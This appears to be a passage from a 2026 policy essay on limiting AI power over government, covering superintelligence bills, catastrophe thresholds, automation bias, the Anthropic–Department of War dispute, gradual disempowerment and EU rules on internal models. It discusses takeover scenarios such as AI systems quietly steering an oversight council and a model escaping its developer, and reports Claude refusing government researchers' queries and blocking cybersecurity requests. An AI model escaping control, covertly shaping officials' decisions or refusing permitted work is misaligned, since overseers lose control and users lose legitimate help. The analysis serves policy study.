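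The definition had been broader about three weeks earlier. A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems able to disempower humanity "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Dropping "match" raised the threshold for the first kind of system. Dropping "undermining" matters more here, because a system that left every official in place while quietly determining their decisions would undermine a government but would be hard to call an overthrow.

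The bill would also pause development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Unlike the ban, the pause has a numerical threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year. The ban extends to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the reference to deception could cover ordinary chatbots.

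Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison but is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

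The ban sets a capability threshold even though its definition contains no figure, because someone would have to test the system against people in "most domains". A prohibition on using AI to take over a government does not depend on the system's capability, because a prosecutor would have to prove what somebody did.

### A takeover without casualties

Other bills define catastrophe by the number of people harmed or the amount of damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's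 control. California's SB 53 applies the same figures to a single incident.

A bloodless takeover would almost certainly fall outside this definition. In the 80,000 Hours story about Apex AI, the company's systems come to draft most of the oversight council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information the other members see. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but have no need to. Nobody has died, and although the country may have lost far more than $1 billion through bad decisions, tracing the loss to one imminent threat would be hard. The cause doesn't fit either, because the systems never escape Apex's control and do exactly what the company wants.

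The list of causes would exclude even some violent takeovers. Suppose a president orders AI-controlled drones to clear the parliament building and they kill 60 people. The death toll is high enough, but the law wouldn't apply because the drones aren't a biological weapon, attacked people rather than computers, and obeyed their orders. It would apply if the drones killed the same 60 people in a mutiny.

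Anthropic warns on its website that a few companies or countries "could lock in advantages that leave others behind". Yet the legislative framework it published in June recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI and the acceleration of AI development. The list doesn't include people using AI to seize political power, although the constitution forbids Claude to help them do so.

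There is good reason to keep the phrase "legitimate government" out of a law on emergency shutdowns. An official who could suspend any model that threatened such a government could use the power against a rival's supplier or a newspaper's research tools. Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department request a suspension and only a federal judge in Washington order one, and would bar every other department from suspending a model. Anthropic has already lost access to models by another route, when export controls cut off two of them from 12 June 2026 until the start of July. The draft also serves Anthropic's interest as a regulated company, since a high and narrow threshold makes suspensions rare.

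A count of deaths and damage may therefore suit a law that lets the government switch off a model at short notice, but it doesn't protect the government's own decisions. That would need a separate prohibition, enforced through criminal trials, contract terms and audits, which would give a judge or auditor months to examine whether officials had been directing the model or the model had been directing them.

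### Whether the official still decides

The most serious weakness of a reserved power is that a human can sign off on decisions that a machine has in effect made. For example, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a computer system to help reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process, but a doctor had formally signed every refusal.

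Public officials have also accepted automated advice almost without exception. In 2014 Polish job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based largely on a 24-question interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. The explanations it gives include lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor. The figure alone can't prove that clerks deferred too much, since they would also have made few changes if the profiles had been excellent.

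In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. The study was small, and its results may not carry over to government decisions such as appeals.

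*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a less alarming result from three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is good evidence against a special deference to algorithms, but it doesn't show that people resist bad advice, because they may defer to both sources equally. The civil servants also took part soon after a national scandal over the use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which had probably made them more careful.

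Staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better still. Their software displays a risk score for each report, and a fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information about the family.

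These studies suggest that how much people defer to a system depends heavily on their working conditions. People catch errors when they have time, independent information and permission to disagree. All the studies involved systems that produced a score or a category. A language model can also write a fluent justification and select which facts to mention, which probably makes its errors harder to notice.

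Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He warned that the policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems. He would require agencies to show evidence in advance that their staff can oversee the system.

Defenders of reserved powers can reply with rules about how officials work, the simplest being a minimum time per decision. An official who signs 400 rulings in a seven-hour day spends 63 seconds on each. If the law required ten minutes per ruling, the ministry would need ten officials for the same work. Officials may still approve rulings without thinking about them, but the rule removes the ministry's incentive to push cases through in seconds.

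Audits of how often officials overturn the advice are harder to use. A rate of 0.58% would be far too low if the system were wrong in 5% of cases, because officials would be correcting at most about one error in nine, but it would be respectable if the system were wrong in 0.6%. A legal minimum rate would be worse, since officials could meet it by overturning sound decisions. Auditors could instead plant errors, as airport security services do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If an auditor slipped 200 faulty drafts into a year's work and officials stopped 60, the ministry would know that they caught 30% of the planted errors, regardless of how good the system's own drafts were.

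Officials could also record their own view before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that forced people to think first or to wait for the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and a ministry under pressure to clear a backlog would probably dislike them too.

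All of these remedies work only if a human can recognise a bad decision by looking at it. That may remain possible for benefits claims for a long time, but it may already be impossible for a budget forecast that draws on millions of records, where an auditor would struggle even to plant a convincing error. A reserved power therefore depends more on AI capability than its wording suggests, because its value depends on the gap between what the system can do and what the official can check.

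A ministry can have officials decide a random tenth of benefits cases without AI help, which preserves their ability to check the system and provides a baseline for judging it. This practice gets harder to defend as the system improves. If the system made half as many mistakes as the officials, some people in that tenth would lose their benefits through errors it would have avoided, and they would have good reason to complain.

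## The case that such limits fail or do harm

The limits described so far all rest on the assumption that restraining AI systems, developers or officials gives the public more say over government. Some critics think such limits would instead protect the largest AI companies from competition, or transfer the companies' power to the state. Others expect the limits to stay in force without restraining anyone. These objections need separate answers, because a critic who wants less regulation may share few concerns with one who thinks regulation will come too late.

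### Shielding the leading companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies and the US government to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety measures can keep up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* replies that this would create a cartel. The leading developers lose money, it argues, because each has to keep spending to match the others. If they all slow down together, each can spend less without fearing that a rival will overtake it. Such agreements risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that companies can hold certain conversations about safety. Burdensome rules would also hurt new companies most, and an agreement with China could ease the pressure from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download.

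The article compares Amodei to Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Great Depression that trade associations should keep prices high. Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The article claims that American railroads lobbied for published rates because publication exposed any company that secretly undercut the others. By the same logic, inspections that let AI companies verify each other's safety commitments could help them enforce an agreement to hold back.

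The article casts equal doubt on the assessors. Amodei wants permanent outside evaluators inside each leading company. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to The American Conservative, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. None of this shows that either assessor has been lenient with Anthropic, but an assessor that earns $200 million a year from the company it assesses has an obvious reason to keep that company happy.

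Defenders of limits can answer the complaint that limits burden new companies by proposing tiered duties. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for the largest developers. Tiering doesn't fully answer the cartel charge, since Swope's plan also exempted small firms. But an exemption makes a cartel less attractive to the leading companies, because smaller rivals can continue at full speed while the leaders slow down. Only a rule that binds everyone would protect the leaders from those rivals, and that rule would burden newcomers. The exemption works less well if catching up takes billions of dollars of computing power, because few small companies could raise the money.

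The best answer to the complaint about assessors is public oversight. Ball's 2025 framework would have a government authorise and oversee the private bodies that certify developers. Critics could still object that it would protect only certified developers from some lawsuits. A stricter design would let the regulator collect the fees as a levy and choose each company's assessor, so the assessor wouldn't depend on the company for its next contract. But the regulator might still hire most of its experts from the same few laboratories.

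The objection that limits protect incumbents applies more strongly to some limits than to others. A licence or reporting duty costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it tends to favour large companies. A cap on the share of a ministry's work that one supplier may handle instead shifts business from the incumbent to a rival. Concern about incumbents is therefore a reason to prefer limits on dependence to a general licence for developing AI.

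### Anthropic and the Department of War

Limits on developers may also strengthen the state. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. They would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly arranging to deactivate its systems if a government used them to seize power. Government oversight of AI laboratories involves the same trade-off. She worries that such measures may only move the danger from one actor to another.

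Two months later, Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, fell out over a similar question. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced these restrictions through both its contract and safeguards built into the models.

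The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. He objected to a supplier having the final word. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", and threatened to end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does.

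On 26 February 2026 Amodei rejected the department's latest contract wording, which Anthropic said had "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's response. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

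Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, after seeing the government's full record, which she called "slim". As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system, and she held that it didn't cover Anthropic. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Her permanent injunction still blocks the designation made under that statute.

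The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

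The 2018 act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than by an adversary, and the majority concluded that the department didn't need to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence of two earlier problems: Claude had turned down queries from researchers who worked for a government agency, and Anthropic had said that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. The dissenting judge read the act as requiring malicious intent.

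Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

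Meanwhile, the department replaced Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration to other models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, confirmed on 20 November that the department wasn't using Claude for war activities. He described the forbidden uses as battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic named in February.

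### Who was claiming sovereign power

The government's supporters see a private company claiming a veto over war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a brief that the America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. The brief argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. If a commander learned mid-operation that Claude wouldn't plan the next stage, a company's terms of use would have decided a military question, and voters couldn't remove the people who wrote those terms.

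Anthropic's supporters see a government using its buying power to punish a company that wouldn't obey. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right not to sell certain uses of his product. The department could have escaped Anthropic's terms by ending the contract, but the government also tried to cut the company off from every defence contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, in its petition, that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, officials could now use a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

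The phrase "any lawful purpose" is open to definitional drift. In his refusal, reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei notes that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across a whole population. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore permits more surveillance each year, even if neither the contract nor the law changes. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't settle the matter, because he and Amodei may mean different things by "mass surveillance".

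Anthropic's control over governance was partial and temporary. The department needed about seven months to move its work elsewhere, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The government's power over Anthropic was also limited. Lin blocked one designation, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Still, the government could replace Anthropic and didn't have to accept its terms.

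The best reply to this objection is that a legislature can restrict developers without giving their power to ministers. Congress could decide whether the military may use autonomous weapons or compile purchased records about citizens, and its decision would bind the department whichever supplier the department used. A procurement law could require a supplier that objects to a new use to maintain its existing services during a fixed handover period. The same law could let the government end the contract but not penalise the supplier's other business. These rules would restrain both sides, but they depend on judges willing to enforce them against the government. The appeals court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security, and it might read a new statute the same way.

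### Checks that survive only on paper

One objection is that a limit may stop working even while everyone obeys it. Hadshar told Qureshi that she doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. People in such a country might keep the right to strike, but a company with no human staff could ignore them.

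Hadshar extends the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* to large companies, which also need the cooperation of many people. Those people can refuse to cooperate, and nobody can confiscate their ability to work. Stead and Hobbs, who call the Anthropic dispute a "warning shot", list the loss of this leverage, which they term human redundancy, as a route to entrenched power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone is trying to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. People also exert explicit control, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work and thought. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens than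 one funded by taxes on their wages. Losing influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also affect the economy. They warn that people could permanently lose control of all three, even if each step seemed reasonable.

The argument has three premises:

- Elections, laws and strikes restrain powerful people because those people need the cooperation of many others.
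- AI will eventually do most of the work for which they need that cooperation.
- Nothing else will give ordinary people comparable leverage.

If all of these are true, elections, laws and strikes could still exist without restraining anyone, and so could a legal limit on AI power.

The premise about cooperation is plausible but incomplete. Politicians compete for the votes of retired people, who can't go on strike, so voting can protect people who have no labour to withhold. But voting works partly because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result. The premise about automation is a forecast. Hadshar herself said that if AI had stopped improving in December 2025, she would have worried only about moderate concentrations of power.

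The weakest premise is that nothing will replace the lost leverage, because it rules out untried remedies. Courts and legislatures could use their own AI systems to check the executive, and powerful rivals might still need public support against each other. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems, and thinks AI tools that help people coordinate might make the majority stronger than it has been. Such tools could also help people plan a coup.

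### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026) provides the strongest support for that premise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines whether institutions could supervise a system far more capable than any human. Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He applies six tests to existing institutions, and then to an imagined superintelligent system with authority over one part of government.

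| Test | Question | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Wisconsin judges may consult a secret risk score when sentencing, but it can't determine the sentence | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, question it and impose consequences? | Central banks | Badly weakened, but better tools for interpreting AI might help |
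| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who served for at most six months | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it have only the authority it needs? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
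| Resilience | Can government still function if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The existing institutions have obvious faults. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU regulation on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the draft, citing a lack of political support, but the rules would have allowed it to go ahead. Even so, Rost finds such arrangements workable because the people who oversee an expert body can still judge its performance. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target. If the bank explains itself poorly, they can question its leaders and replace them if the answers are bad, so one check can make up for a weakness in another.

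Rost argues that these checks fail together when a system is far beyond its overseers' understanding. Publishing its reasoning doesn't help if nobody can follow it, questioning it doesn't help if nobody can evaluate the answers, and the system may be able to avoid any penalty. He imagines a system that has a narrow constitutional mandate, needs periodic renewal and at least tries to do its job, and that humans have the legal right to override. Its authority still tends to grow, because legislatures give it more work when it has done well, a crisis leads it to act outside its mandate and win approval afterwards, and no clear line separates its own subject from neighbouring ones. An expiry date is a much weaker safeguard if the legislature can't tell whether renewal would be a mistake.

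Critics could say that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't reject everything. But he defines a gap in ability as "radical" when overseers can no longer judge a system well enough for the usual checks to work. It is therefore partly true by definition that the checks fail beyond that point, and the definition leaves open when, or whether, real systems will reach it. He also considers only a single system, and accepts that several systems checking each other might do better. His paper shows what would happen if human overseers fell that far behind, but not that overseers with capable AI systems of their own would do so.

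Even if the premise is right, limits can still be useful today, while governments and companies need people. The premise is a reason to prefer limits that preserve this need, such as a rule that certain military orders must go through human officers, who may refuse unlawful ones. Such rules would become more expensive as machines improved, and a government in a war or a budget crisis would be tempted to drop them.

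### Competition, open models and liability

Critics who fear an AI cartel prefer competition. The Department of War's move away from Claude partly supports them, because a customer with alternatives can escape a supplier's demands. But competition does less to protect citizens from the state, because as long as one capable developer accepts every lawful use, the department can buy from it and other developers' restrictions will protect nobody.

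Wide access to models has similar advantages and drawbacks. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face couldn't use Claude to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked cybersecurity requests, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. A ministry that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw it. Opposition parties, journalists and courts could use the same model to check the ministry's work. But a faction planning to seize power could also use it, and no company could stop them.

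*Law Proofing the Future* recommends letting courts deal with harm after it happens. This can work well when a benefits system wrongly rejects 2,000 claims, because the victims know what they have lost and whom to sue. But when a supplier slowly gains influence over a ministry, there is no single loss and no obvious claimant. Litigation is slow even when the claimant is rich and the injury is clear. Anthropic sued in March and still had no final answer more than eight months later, and by then its customer had moved to other models.

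## Whether capability or exposure better tracks power over government

People who want limits on AI power disagree about whether capability or exposure should trigger them. A capability threshold lets a regulator act before officials depend on a system, while an exposure threshold does not apply to systems that nobody uses.

Each kind of trigger misses some systems that the other would catch. The table applies four triggers to four systems. Size means training compute above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, capability means test scores close to those of the best models, and reach means tens of millions of direct users. Dependence means that the system contributes to more than a quarter of the decisions made under a particular law, or that an agency couldn't replace it within a set time.

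| System | Size | Capability | Reach | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that only its developer uses | Yes | Yes, if a regulator can test it | No | No |
| Middling chatbot with tens of millions of users | Possibly | No | Yes | No |
| Modest model that decides a ministry's benefit claims | No | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model that many agencies run separately | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Probably not | Yes, in agencies that rely on it heavily |

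No single trigger covers all four. Even a law that combined capability with reach would not cover the benefits model, which has the most direct power over public decisions.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the EU's AI Act classifies "high-risk" systems by their intended use, and models with systemic risk by their capabilities and potential impact. Software that helps an authority decide who is eligible for essential benefits is on the high-risk list, even if the model it runs on is weak. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, while the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. For now, the EU is enforcing duties that depend mainly on capability and has postponed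 many that depend on use.

A reporting scheme can easily miss an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because its users are scattered. The scheme that Röttger and colleagues propose would exempt organisations with fewer than a few thousand users. If 200 agencies each ran the model for 900 staff, 180,000 officials would be using it and the regulator might receive no reports. A slant in the model would affect decisions in all 200 agencies at once, even though each might seem safely independent because no supplier could cut it off. Somebody would have to compare the agencies' records to notice the slant.

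### Two invented illustrations

Suppose a ministry uses the same model for several years, so the model's score on a capability test stays the same. At first the model decides 20% of cases and officials overturn 10% of its decisions, so 18% of the ministry's cases end with the model's decision (0.20 × 0.90). Later the model decides 80% of cases and officials overturn only 1% of its decisions, so about 79% of cases end with the model's decision (0.80 × 0.99).

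Most of this increase comes from the model deciding more cases. If officials had kept overturning 10% of its decisions, the figure would still have reached 72%. If the model had kept deciding only 20% of cases, the fall in the overturn rate would have raised the figure from 18% to just under 20%. A regulator who watched only the overturn rate would miss most of the change. The model is the same, so the fall in that rate can't be due to a better model, but the ministry may be giving it easier cases.

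In the second illustration, a chatbot with 45 million users argues for one side of a political question and persuades 1% of them, or 450,000 people. The developer then installs a model that persuades 5%, or 2.25 million, but the chatbot's status under a reach threshold stays the same because it still has 45 million users.

In both cases, the system's influence is the number of decisions or people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each. A trigger that measures only one of these will miss growth in the other. The choice between capability and exposure therefore depends partly on which varies more in practice.

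### What the persuasion experiments show

The most detailed evidence on capability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

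The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversations, and how much further AI moved it.

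| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

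The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

AI seems to be more persuasive mainly because it can provide more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

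This finding complicates capability thresholds, because a model's persuasiveness depends on the product around it. A regulator who tested a model with a strict word limit could seriously underestimate it. The study also provides better evidence on how AI compares with people than on how stronger models compare with weaker ones, because its main results combine several models, including ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was, however, consistently the best.

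The follow-up results favour exposure. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. One conversation with even a very persuasive system therefore has little lasting effect, and the system's influence on an election probably depends heavily on how often people talk to it and how close to the vote they do so.

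Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Their figures fit this, because AI moved opinion less than three times as far as random online workers did, while the number of people in the EU using ChatGPT's search feature grew almost seventeenfold in about two years. They also doubt that many people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

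Capability could still matter a lot if only one side had access to the best model. If both sides in a campaign use the same model, its persuasiveness gives neither an advantage, but the developer could favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The developer's power then comes from both how many campaigns and voters use the model and how persuasive it is.

The strongest evidence that capability tracks power over government better than exposure does comes from outside politics. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the first reported case of its kind. The attack shows that a system with no public users can affect outsiders.

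### How much of government's work AI does

There is much less evidence about exposure inside government, because official inventories count projects rather than decisions. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2025) found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

These figures show rapid adoption, but they're already old and are a poor measure of control. A tool that summarises meetings counts as one use, as does a system that screens every application an agency receives. In the first illustration, the ministry's inventory would list one system whether it was used in 20% of cases or 80%.

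A system can also shape many decisions without being very capable. Clerks in Polish job centres almost never overruled the software they used, though it would not count as advanced AI by any measure.

The Department of War's slow move away from Claude also suggests that exposure tracks power over government better than capability does. Several developers offered capable models, so the delay probably came mostly from how far the department had built Claude into its operations.

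For functions that a government has already automated, dependence seems a better guide to control than capability. Capability is more useful as a warning, because a ministry can safely hand over only the work that some model can do. If a new model can draft sound planning decisions, an audit office could check planning departments for automation before their experienced staff leave. But a ministry may also hand over work that a model does badly to save money, and a capability threshold would give no warning of that.

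### Why EU rules largely miss internal use

Exposure thresholds are weakest for models that stay inside the companies that built them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. He also cites a May 2026 METR estimate that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. A developer could use such a model to find the argument most likely to persuade each member of a parliamentary committee, and the members would see only the developer's letters.

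Pistillo calls it an "open question" whether the EU AI Act covers this. It is unclear partly because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the software that lets people or programs use it. The Act applies to a system once its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. It also excludes research, testing and development before those points. The preamble adds an exemption for a model that a company uses for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

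Pistillo thinks the Act may nevertheless cover a good deal of internal use. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. On this reading, a developer that gave its European staff an internal coding agent would bring the underlying model under the Act. The Act makes a narrow exception for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

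An American developer could avoid this by limiting the system to its staff in the United States. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. It might therefore apply if a company used an internal model in California to draft a legislative proposal and sent the proposal to Brussels. That would stretch the provision well beyond Pistillo's example, in which a company shares an internal system's research results with its European staff.

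Other lawyers read the Act more narrowly. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside it. He doesn't expect the Digital Services Act to help much either, because an internal model isn't part of the search engine or platform that the Commission has designated.

The Commission has taken a position between these two. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission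 may open formal investigations in December or January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

Even if the courts uphold the Commission's interpretation, it would apply to internal models only after something had gone wrong. It wouldn't cover a model that never escaped and did what its developer asked, such as planning a lobbying campaign.

California's SB 53 is clearer, because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. But its definition of catastrophe is too narrow to cover a quiet gain in political influence. A law meant to protect public decisions could use a size or capability threshold to identify developers with powerful internal models, then require them to disclose any work those models did on lobbying or legislation.

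### Measurements that would settle the question

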